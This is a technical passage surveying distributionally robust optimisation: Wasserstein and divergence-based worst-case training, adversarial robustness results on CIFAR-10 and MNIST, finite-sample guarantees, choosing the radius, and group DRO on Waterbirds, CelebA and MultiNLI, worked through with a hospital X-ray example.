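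Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that this greedy order is optimal when the loss counts errors. The problem is a fractional knapsack, in which the adversary starts with the correctly classified inputs that have the smallest margins, meaning distances to the boundary. If the radius is too small to move any whole example to the boundary, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the radius divided by the smallest margin. With a radius of 0.03 and a smallest margin of 0.1, the error rises by 0.03/0.1 = 0.3.

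For a small enough radius, DRO therefore picks the classifier with the fewest training errors and, among those, the largest minimum margin. With a larger radius, it maximises the average of some fraction of the smallest margins, which is CVaR applied to distances instead of losses. For linear classifiers, this is equivalent to minimising a regularised "ramp" loss, which stops growing once an example is far enough on the wrong side, so a mislabelled X-ray has limited influence. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's numerical tests, this made the method more robust to wrong labels than the hinge loss, a standard loss that keeps growing.

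### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues avoid the hard limit altogether. They fix the penalty λ from the Wasserstein dual and minimise the average of

φ(θ; zᵢ) = sup over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − λ × cost(z, zᵢ) ]

In the experiments, the transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance between images, and labels cannot change. The algorithm is the fixed-λ search from the previous section, which moves each image by 15 steps of gradient ascent before it updates the network. The drawback of this simple method is that the radius is not set in advance. The achieved radius is the average transport cost of the moves, so it is known only after they have been computed.

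The penalty makes the inner search easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty weight λ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. In one dimension, the loss then has curvature at most L. A cost of half the squared distance has curvature 1, so the loss minus λ times the cost has curvature at most L − λ. If λ is greater than L, the objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

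For example, suppose the loss near an image rises by 2d + 2d² after a move of d, which gives it a curvature of 4. With λ = 10, the search maximises 2d + 2d² − 5d² = 2d − 3d² and stops at d = 1/3. With λ = 3, the objective is 2d + 0.5d², which keeps rising until the loss starts to level off far from the image. The objective may then have several peaks, and the search is not guaranteed to find the highest. The method's guarantee therefore requires a large λ, which keeps the moves short and limits the guarantee to small to moderate robustness.

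Under the concavity condition, stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the penalised loss at the same rate as ordinary nonconvex training, up to an error from the approximate inner search. ReLU networks do not meet the condition because their gradients are discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues use smoother ELU activations. In their test on the MNIST handwritten digits, the trained network met the condition on 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial methods.

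### What the certificate promises

The certificate is an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution within transport cost r of the true one:

worst-case expected loss ≤ λr + (1/n) Σ φ(θ; zᵢ) + statistical error

The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training data, for all θ, r and λ at once. The first two terms come from the dual. The third accounts for the difference between the training sample and the true distribution, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

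Suppose again that λ = 10 and that the search moves each of the four X-rays by 0.1, which raises each loss by 0.2 and the average loss from 0.5 to 0.7. The average squared distance moved is 0.01, so the average of φ is 0.7 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.6. The certificate is then 0.6 + 10r plus the statistical error. At r = 0.01, the radius these moves reach, the first two terms add up to 0.7, exactly the worst case for the training sample. At r = 0.04 they add up to 1.0, which is still a valid bound but may be well above the worst case.

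The certificate covers the average loss and does not guarantee the label of any single X-ray. Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical error may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate. A bound for a given test set has no such error term, but it applies only to those images. Both bounds also require the true maximum in φ. If the ascent stops at a lower peak, it underestimates φ, and the computed bound may fall below the true worst case.

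On MNIST, the penalised method and the rival methods all reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. The penalised method made the fewest errors under PGD attacks with small perturbations. It did worse than other adversarial methods against large perturbations, for which λ has to be small and the concavity argument fails.

### What the attack experiments measure

The later experiments mostly use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. They report clean accuracy, measured on the original test images, and robust accuracy, measured on test images altered by an attack. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, usually lowers accuracy more than PGD alone.

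The attacked photographs come from the same collection as the training images, so robust accuracy measures resistance to deliberate changes in images like those used in training. Accuracy on images from a new scanner has to be tested separately. Robust accuracy also depends only on the predicted label, so a wrong answer at 51% confidence counts the same as one at 99%. It therefore can't show whether adversarial training makes the network's confidence better calibrated.

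### Learning the penalty during training

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) extends the connection to two other popular methods, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's predictions for the original and the perturbed image. MART uses a similar penalty but gives more weight to images whose correct label gets a low probability. Both losses depend on two versions of the image, so Bui and colleagues represent each training example as a triple (x, x, y). Only the first copy can move, because any change to the second copy or the label has infinite transport cost.

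Standard adversarial training methods are a special case in which the cost equals the distance up to ε and is infinite beyond it. Every permitted move then costs at most ε, so the total penalty never exceeds the λε term in the dual. Raising λ above zero therefore cannot lower the dual value, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary worst case within ε of each image. The shared budget has no effect here because the limit on each image already ensures that the budget is met.

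Their new method makes the cost rise steeply beyond ε instead of becoming infinite. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) likewise describes this as relaxing a hard constraint into a soft penalty. The method also learns λ, lowering it after each batch if the average cost of the moves is below ε and raising it if the average is above ε. Because one λ applies to all images, they now share a budget, and an image with a steep loss can move further than the others. When Bui and colleagues tried the fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues, it did not reach reasonable performance.

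On CIFAR-10 the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4 | 46.0 | 42.5 |
| PGD training with learned penalty | 86.4 | 48.9 | 44.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| TRADES with learned penalty | 84.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 | 53.3 | 48.2 |
| MART with learned penalty | 80.1 | 54.1 | 49.1 |

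Under AutoAttack, the learned penalty adds 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points to accuracy, less than the difference between PGD training and TRADES. The gains appear far larger on MNIST when the attack exceeds the training limit of 0.3. At 0.35, accuracy under PGD was 21.1% after PGD training and 90.1% with the learned penalty, probably because the soft penalty lets some training images move beyond 0.3. These larger attacks used only PGD, so the gap could shrink under a stronger attack.

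### Attacks that share a budget

Bai and colleagues use a first-order approximation instead of the dual. Let V(δ) be the worst-case expected loss over an order-p ball of radius δ, and let g be the size of the loss gradient at an image. For small δ,

V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δ × (average of g^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The loss rises by δ times the mean gradient norm when p = ∞ (q = 1), and by δ times the root mean square gradient norm when p = 2 (q = 2). When p = 2, the attack also moves each image by a distance proportional to its gradient norm.

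Suppose the loss has a gradient of 7 at an image near the decision boundary and 1 at an image far from it. The root mean square of the two gradients is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. With δ = 0.1, the order-2 attack moves the first image by 0.14 and the second by 0.02, so the first accounts for 98% of the total squared distance. The mean loss rises by about 0.5, compared with about 0.4 for an attack that moves both images by 0.1.

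This allocation works well for an adversary trying to raise the loss, but poorly for one trying to cause errors. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is often steepest on images that the network already misclassifies, and moving them causes no new errors. Bai and colleagues therefore designed an attack loss that is flat once an image is misclassified. They also argue that such an attack should move images far from the boundary more aggressively, which is compatible with the greedy rule above. With a budget of 0.2 in the earlier two-image example, the near X-ray still uses only 0.05, leaving 0.15 for the distant one.

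Leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially robust networks, averaged 57.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per image. The order-2 attack with the same radius lowered the average to 45.46%. This result depended heavily on the attack loss, since the order-2 attack left accuracy at 61.32% with cross-entropy and at 79.00% with another standard attack loss.

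The order-2 attack can move half the images by up to 11.3/255 if it leaves the other half unchanged, so the fall from 57.66% to 45.46% does not mean that AutoAttack missed errors within its own limit. The result shows that robustness at one fixed distance is a poor guide to what happens slightly beyond it.

The same approximation gives an estimated lower bound on the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack. Computing this bound together with an upper bound took 0.55 seconds per 100 images for one common architecture, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. The lower bound is reliable only for small perturbations. At 8/255, it exceeded the measured value for some networks.

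### Training against a shared budget

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) turns the order-2 attack into a training method. The method replaces the fixed limit in TRADES with an order-2 budget, finds the perturbations using the attack loss that ignores misclassified images, and updates the weights with cross-entropy. Sharing a budget across the whole training set would require computing gradients for every image after each update, so the algorithm estimates the root-mean-square gradient from a random 10% of the images and gives each batch a budget in proportion to its own gradients.

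The method fine-tunes networks that are already robust. Bai and colleagues took five from RobustBench and trained each for up to 20 further epochs (passes through the data) on the original CIFAR-10 images. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step attacks at a radius of 8/255, which are weaker than AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Original training of the network | Clean | Fixed limit per image | Shared order-2 budget |
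|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES, 2019) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra images (2020) | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images (2023, first network) | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images (2023, second network) | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

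Accuracy against the shared-budget attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 points across the five networks, but clean accuracy fell for all five. Robustness to fixed-limit attacks fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points in the three networks previously trained on additional images, although the paper's abstract describes it as maintained. Bai and colleagues suggest that this loss came from fine-tuning on the original images alone.

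These are also the best results from several settings tried for each network. With a higher learning rate for all layers, the clean accuracy of the first synthetic-data network fell to 57.68%. Each network is compared with itself before fine-tuning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the shared budget from that of 20 more epochs of adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images if training continues for too long. Rice and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this problem, called robust overfitting, which typically begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the learned-penalty method of Bui and colleagues has the same problem. They attribute it to sampling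 error, the difference between the training images and the distribution that produced them, which a Wasserstein ball around the training images does not treat separately.

Their ambiguity set therefore has two stages. The adversary first moves the training examples within a Wasserstein budget, then changes the resulting distribution within a KL budget γ. In practice, the algorithm moves the images in each batch by the learned-penalty method and gives them new weights pᵢ that maximise the weighted loss, subject to

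(1/n) Σ log(1/(n pᵢ)) ≤ γ

This is the KL divergence of the equal weights from the new ones, whereas the ordinary KL ball uses the opposite direction. No weight can reach zero, because the logarithm would become infinite. Suppose the first stage raises the four X-ray losses to 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5. At the default γ = 0.1, the new weights are about 0.16, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.46, and the expected loss rises from 0.70 to 0.93.

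Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case expected loss over their set of distributions is at least the true expected loss. With a slightly larger Wasserstein budget, the result also covers the loss under attack. The guarantee probably does not apply to CIFAR-10, because it requires γn to exceed the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With 50,000 images, γ = 0.1 and a limit of 8/255, the number of balls would have to be below about 900. Liu and colleagues argue that this number is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways, but even a 26-dimensional unit cube would need roughly 10³⁹ balls. The full set also includes distributions with entirely new inputs, while the algorithm only reweights the images it has moved.

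Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, three times per method, with perturbations limited to 8/255. They included an earlier method by Bennouna and colleagues that also combines perturbations with a KL set. The PGD columns below use a 10-step attack, and the AutoAttack figures appear to be for the final networks. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, best epoch | PGD, final epoch | AutoAttack |
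|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 | 41.62 |
| Learned penalty | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 | 42.81 |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 | 41.99 |
| Learned penalty with KL reweighting | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 | 44.06 |

Reweighting cut the fall in robust accuracy after the best epoch from 6.6 points to 3.4, partly by lowering the peak. At its best epoch, the reweighted network was less robust than those from PGD training and from the learned penalty alone, and a larger network showed the same pattern. On these figures, the method therefore helps when training runs to the end, but not when it stops at the peak of robust accuracy on held-out images. Doubling γ to 0.2 reduced overfitting further, but clean accuracy fell to 80.4%.

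Robust overfitting was most visible in the loss on attacked test images, which rose sharply for both PGD training and the learned penalty. Cross-entropy rises when a network makes more errors or becomes more confident in its existing errors, so the loss curves alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

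## What do the guarantees promise, and how large a shift should be assumed?

A DRO guarantee can address two risks. The first is that the training images are only a sample from hospital A, so their average loss may understate the expected loss under A's true distribution P. The second is that hospital B's distribution Q may differ from P, however many images hospital A supplies. If the ambiguity set contains P, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the expected loss at hospital A. This guarantee extends to hospital B only if the set also contains Q.

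The two risks call for very different radii. With a chi-square divergence of radius r, the worst case is the mean loss plus √(r × variance). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, note that earlier work by Duchi, Namkoong and others shrinks r in proportion to 1/n because that work guards only against chance variation in the sample. At r = 2.7/n, the added term is 1.64 standard errors, so the worst case is roughly the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the expected loss of one fixed network.

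Suppose hospital A has 50,000 X-rays and their losses have a variance of 0.225, as in the earlier example. The added term is then 0.0035. A ball of this radius lets the share of bedside X-rays rise from 5% to about 5.2%. To include the rise to 40% at hospital B, the ball needs a radius of r = 2.6, which is nearly 50,000 times as large.

For Wasserstein balls, the triangle inequality separates the two risks. Write P̂ for the empirical distribution:

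W₁(P̂, Q) ≤ W₁(P̂, P) + W₁(P, Q)

The first term on the right is sampling error, which falls to zero as n grows, and the second is the shift, which stays the same. The radius must therefore cover both the sampling error and the shift to be certain of covering Q. A radius that shrinks to zero eventually excludes every Q other than P. Li and colleagues point out that most existing bounds require such a radius, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting but not for large shifts.

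### Why the classical radius hardly shrinks

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein DRO. According to the summary in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020), the ball contains P with high probability if its radius is proportional to n^(−1/max(2, d)), where d is now the dimension of the data. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected loss under P for every network at once.

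The exponent reflects the gaps between training examples. Turning P̂ into P means moving probability from the examples into the empty space around them. If n points spread evenly over a square, the gaps are proportional to n^(−1/2). In a cube they are proportional to n^(−1/3), and in d dimensions to n^(−1/d). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and the factor is

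50,000^(−1/3072) ≈ 0.9965

The radius for 50,000 images is therefore only 0.35% smaller than the radius for one image. Halving the radius would take 2^3072 times as many images, a number with 925 digits.

Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If the rate depended on the 26 or so independent directions that Liu and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10, the factor would be 0.66, and halving the radius would still take 67 million times as many images.

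### How a smaller radius can be enough

A useful guarantee does not require the ball to contain P. Blanchet and co-authors looked for the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with high probability, at least one distribution that shares an optimal model with P. That radius is proportional to 1/√n, but their result holds only in the limit as n grows with the dimension fixed. Gao takes a different route and proves, for finite samples, that the worst-case loss can be an upper bound on the expected loss under P even if P lies outside the ball. For one fixed network and an order-1 ball, the argument has three steps:

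1. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the expected loss exceeds the average training loss by at most L√(τt/n), where τ measures how widely the data spread.
2. The worst case over a ball of radius r exceeds the average training loss by exactly L × r if the loss keeps its steepest slope far from the data and inputs can move that far.
3. Both amounts are proportional to L, so r = √(τt/n) is large enough whatever L is.

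The number of pixels affects the radius only through τ. For data in a region of diameter D, Gao gives τ = 2D². Images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 have a diameter of about 55 in Euclidean distance. With t = 3, which gives a probability of 95%, the radius is 0.61 for 50,000 images and 0.061 for 5 million. For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.7.

The classical rate implies that a ball this small would not normally contain P, let alone Q. The ball acts as a penalty on steep losses, just large enough to offset the training average's tendency to underestimate the expected loss under P.

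### Do deep networks meet the assumptions?

Training chooses among many networks, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. One way to extend it is to cover the space of possible weights with N small balls, which changes the radius to √(τ(t + log N)/n). With the standard bound on N, the radius grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights. For a network with 11 million weights, the radius would be about 3,900 even if the weight space had a diameter of only 1. That is 70 times the diameter of the image space, so the ball of distributions would contain every distribution of images.

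Gao's other approach replaces log N with a local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well losses of limited steepness can fit random noise. This can remove the dependence on the number of weights, and Gao applies it to neural networks with order-2 balls. However, it requires stricter conditions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input must change at a limited rate, which rules out ReLU networks, and the gradient at any one image cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the root mean square gradient.

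The data must also satisfy Talagrand's inequality, which bounds the order-2 Wasserstein distance between P and any other distribution in terms of the square root of their KL divergence. This inequality fails if the data form clusters separated by empty space, as photographs of different classes may do. The order-1 result holds for any bounded data, but its version for DRO lets the adversary move images outside the range of valid pixel values. For standard ReLU networks, the 1/√n rate is therefore a better guide to how the radius should change with n than to its value.

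### Bounds that include the shift

Li and colleagues (2026) bound the excess loss at hospital B, meaning the expected loss there minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve there. They assume bounded data and a bounded loss with Lipschitz constant L. With high probability,

excess loss of ERM ≤ L × W₁(P, Q) + gap + statistical error

excess loss of DRO ≤ L × (distance from Q to the ball around P) + penalty + gap + statistical error

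The gap is the lowest achievable loss at hospital A minus the lowest at hospital B, so it is the same for both methods. Both statistical errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The penalty is how much the worst case within radius r raises the loss of hospital A's best model. A larger radius brings the ball closer to Q but increases the penalty. Earlier bounds only got worse as the radius grew, so they gave no reason to choose a large one.

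Suppose L = 2 and the distance from P to Q is 0.3. The shift term for ERM is then 0.6. DRO with r = 0.3 has no shift term, because the ball contains Q, but its penalty can reach 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the best model at hospital A has a flatter loss with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the penalty is at most 0.3, and the DRO bound is lower than the ERM bound by at least 0.3, apart from statistical error. With the same model and r = 0.6, the penalty could again reach 0.6. The DRO bound is therefore lower when the penalty is smaller than the reduction in the shift term.

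A better upper bound does not ensure a lower loss. In an example by Li and colleagues, the model has a single weight x between 0 and 1, and its loss on a data point z is |1 − xz|. Every training point has z = 1, so ERM gives x = 1. DRO also gives x = 1 for every radius below 1, so the two methods have the same loss on any new data.

A related method, robust satisficing, does change the model in this example. The user sets an acceptable training loss, and the method minimises how much the expected loss can exceed it per unit of Wasserstein distance. If the acceptable loss is 0.6, the method chooses x = 0.4. At z = 3 its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM, but if the data stay at z = 1 its loss is 0.6 and ERM's is zero.

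DRO must beat ERM at hospital B if Q is in the ball around the training data and ERM's expected loss under Q is above the worst-case value that DRO minimised. This follows from the definition of DRO, because the DRO model's expected loss under Q is at most that value. Checking whether ERM's loss is above it takes labelled images from hospital B. If ERM's loss is below the value, ERM may be the better choice for Q even though it does worse on some other distribution in the ball.

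Li and colleagues also compare the two robust methods when the user has partial knowledge of the shift. If its size is known but not its direction, setting r to that size removes the shift term, which favours DRO. If the direction is known but the assumed size is much too small, the satisficing bound can be tighter. These comparisons assume that the expected loss rises at least quadratically away from a single best set of weights. Deep networks violate this assumption, because swapping two hidden units gives different weights with the same outputs. Their simulations model stock orders, not deep networks.

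### Guarantees at a fixed radius

Birrell and Shen keep the radius fixed as n grows, which suits adversarial training and real shifts. Their results cover the soft limits on movement described earlier and the sets that both move and reweight examples. For sets that only move examples, they compare the lowest worst-case loss around the training sample with the lowest around P. The probability that one exceeds the other by at least 2Dₙ + ε is at most

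exp(−2nε²/β²)

Here β is the largest possible loss and Dₙ measures the complexity of the class of models. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the probability is at most 0.00005 for 50,000 images and at most 0.37 for 5,000. Birrell and Shen also prove that, with high probability, a model with the lowest worst-case loss around the sample has nearly the lowest worst-case loss around P. If Q is within the chosen radius of P, the model's loss at hospital B is no higher than its worst-case loss around P.

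The results require a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the input, and they cover only classification when the sets also allow reweighting. They do not show that gradient descent finds the best model. Dₙ falls to zero under suitable assumptions, but for a large network it may still be too large to be useful at realistic sample sizes. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues does not require the loss to be bounded or Lipschitz, but its condition on the sample size probably fails for CIFAR-10.

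### When robust training leaves the errors unchanged

Most of these guarantees concern the training loss, often a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which is a smooth substitute for the error count. But a hospital may care mainly about the number of wrong diagnoses. Hu and colleagues start from the error count itself and prove that, for f-divergence balls, robust training can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

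As in the earlier CVaR example, the classifier with fewer ordinary errors always has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case has reached 100%. The adversary can only shift weight from right answers to wrong ones, so a classifier that makes all its errors on bedside X-rays has the same worst-case error as one with the same number spread evenly.

A surrogate loss does not necessarily change the predictions either. Hu and colleagues prove that, for common losses including cross-entropy, at least one optimal robust classifier makes the same predictions as the best ordinary one. The proof assumes full knowledge of P and a model that can represent any function. For example, suppose 70% of patients with a certain X-ray appearance are ill, and a robust classifier predicts "no finding" for the whole group. The ill patients then have the higher loss, so the adversary gives them even more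 weight, and the classifier could lower its worst-case loss by predicting "diseased", as the best ordinary classifier does.

For real models and finite data, they prove a weaker result. If a model has a single numerical output, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A simple example uses the KL divergence with λ = 1 and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction. The KL weight is then proportional to 1 + exp(−m). Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic loss gives −exp(−m), which is the slope of the exponential loss exp(−m). Robust training is therefore ordinary training with the exponential loss, another standard classification loss that is much more sensitive to wrong labels. At a margin of −5, the slope is about −1 for the logistic loss and −148 for the exponential loss.

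Hu and colleagues tested linear models in 12 comparisons with a KL radius of 0.5. DRO over individual examples made more ordinary errors than ERM in all 12. In four of the comparisons, they merged the original classes into broader ones and measured the error under the worst mix of the original classes. The table gives both error rates, in per cent:

| Data set | Ordinary error: ERM / DRO over examples / DRO over groups | Worst-mix error: ERM / DRO over examples / DRO over groups |
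|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 19.0 / 20.6 / 23.3 | 35.6 / 37.8 / 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 / 44.2 / 40.7 | 62.1 / 66.2 / 50.5 |
| Letters | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2 | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0 |
| MNIST digits | 13.3 / 13.7 / 17.3 | 22.6 / 23.2 / 19.9 |

The main way to avoid this problem is to divide the examples into groups. The adversary must then give every example in a group the same weight, so it matters whether errors are concentrated in one group. DRO over groups had a lower error than ERM on the worst mix of groups in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although its ordinary error was usually higher. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so these gains apply to a shift that the user has correctly anticipated.

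Regression also avoids the problem, because training and testing can use the same loss, though outliers may then dominate. The second argument does not apply to a model that cannot represent every function, but the argument about error counts still does. A lower worst-case cross-entropy may itself be useful when doctors rely on the predicted probabilities.

### The same gap for Wasserstein sets

The argument about error counts does not apply to Wasserstein sets, because their worst-case error also depends on how far each example is from the decision boundary. But cross-entropy can still favour a classifier with a higher worst-case error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the worst-case loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error, for all data sets, radii and classifiers, only if the loss is a positive multiple of the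 error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, because it continues to fall as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

Worst-case cross-entropy can favour a network that is always wrong over one that is always right. Suppose there are ten classes, every image shows a cat, and each of two networks gives the same output for every possible image. The first network gives "dog" a slightly higher logit than "cat" and gives the other eight classes very low logits. It is always wrong, with a loss just above log 2, or 0.69. The second gives all ten classes nearly equal logits, with "cat" slightly ahead. It is always right, but its loss is just below log 10, or 2.30. Moving the images doesn't change either network's output, so these are also the worst-case losses at any radius.

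Le and colleagues prove a similar reversal for two classes, where the worst-case error can be made arbitrarily close to 100%, and for several other losses. These are constructed cases, and the ranking problem also exists at a radius of zero, so it is not a reason to prefer ERM. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria ranked in opposite orders, but they estimated the worst case for these networks using attacks, which give only lower bounds.

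For linear classifiers, the ramp loss of Ho-Nguyen and Wright offers a way to minimise the worst-case error itself. This is harder for deep networks because the exact distance to the decision boundary is difficult to compute. A practical compromise is to train networks with cross-entropy and choose the one with the lowest error rate under attack on held-out images. Classical theory shows that minimising a suitable surrogate loss over all possible functions also minimises the error. But Le and colleagues cite a warning by Ben-David and co-authors that this can fail when the choice of models is limited. The linear classifier with the lowest convex surrogate loss can be wrong almost everywhere even when another linear classifier is right almost everywhere.

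### Choosing the radius

Theory gives a rate for the radius, but the constants are often unknown. A radius proportional to 1/√n protects against overfitting, but not against a shift that does not shrink as the sample grows. The classical radius covers P, but in 3,072 dimensions it is so large that training may become far too cautious.

Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. Held-out images from hospital A measure the loss under P, so cross-validating on them selects the radius that best prevents overfitting and gives no information about the distance to Q. Replacing the ordinary error with the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball does not help, because both select the same settings.

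For groups, Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the ordinary error and the standard deviation of the group errors separately. With the chi-square divergence and a small enough radius r, the error on the worst mix of groups is the ordinary error plus √r times that standard deviation. If the error is 8% on standard X-rays and 40% on the 5% taken at the bedside, the ordinary error is 9.6% and the standard deviation is 7.0 points. At r = 0.5, the worst-mix error is 14.5%, which corresponds to a bedside share of about 20%. Cross-validation can show how much ordinary accuracy is lost at each radius, but the user still has to decide which shift is plausible.

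With labelled images from hospital B, one could choose the radius directly. A small set would give a noisy estimate, though, and images used to choose the radius can't also provide an independent test. The chosen radius may also be wrong for the next hospital.

Domain knowledge can set the radius before any such images arrive. If managers expect the bedside share to be at most 40%, the chi-square radius over the two groups is 2.6. For a change of scanner, the average distance between paired images of the same patients from both machines would give an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Unpaired images are much less useful, because estimating the distance from two separate samples is subject to the same curse of dimensionality.

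A shift size guessed from domain knowledge may be wrong. If it is too small, Q falls outside the ball. If it is too large, the model loses accuracy because it is trained for shifts that never occur. In simulations by Li and colleagues, DRO performed worse the more the assumed shift exceeded the real one. Even a correct size does not specify the direction of the shift, so a Wasserstein ball that covers the new scanner also covers every other change with the same average movement.

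## Does worst-case training raise accuracy on real shifted data?

Group DRO can make a network much more accurate on rare groups if someone has identified the groups in advance and the network does not fit its training data perfectly. Versions of DRO that work without group labels have a weaker record.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They used three data sets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies one of the labels, and defined each group as one combination of clue and label.

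- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". In only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs does the second sentence follow from the first despite such a word.

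The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The average is for the same mix of groups as in training.

| Data set and type of training | Average: ERM / group DRO | Worst group: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 / 97.4 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7 / 96.6 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 / 93.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 / 94.7 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
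| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8 / 93.5 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 / 91.8 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 / 82.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 / 81.4 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, yet did badly on the rarest groups at test time. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help in this situation. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI fit this conclusion, but on Waterbirds the worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher with group DRO.

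Group DRO gains a large advantage over ERM when the network can no longer fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, with the usual penalty on large weights multiplied by 10,000, ERM fit the rarest group poorly. Its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The larger penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

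The benefit is smaller than these rows suggest, because strong regularisation makes ERM perform worse than it could. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-case training raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The gains are still large, but the test groups were the same as the training groups, and the Waterbirds images are artificial.

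### Why a perfect fit defeats reweighting

If every training loss is below 0.001, every weighted average of the losses is also below 0.001. A network that fits all its training data is therefore close to optimal for ERM and for any DRO method that only reweights examples. Many networks can fit the same data, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, the weights do not affect which one training finds.

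Take a linear model with more weights than training examples, and train it by gradient descent on the squared loss. If example i has weight qᵢ, each step is

θ ← θ − η Σ qᵢ (prediction for xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to θ. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them, added to the starting weights, fits all the labels. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must end at that combination, whatever the values of qᵢ along the way.

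Suppose a model starts with its three weights at zero and has two training examples: input (1, 0, 0) with label 1, and input (0, 1, 1) with label 2. The first example changes only the first weight, and the second changes the other two equally. Training ends at (1, 1, 1) whether the loss weights the examples by 0.9 and 0.1 or by 0.1 and 0.9. Model weights of (1, 2, 0) also fit both labels, but gradient descent cannot reach them from zero.

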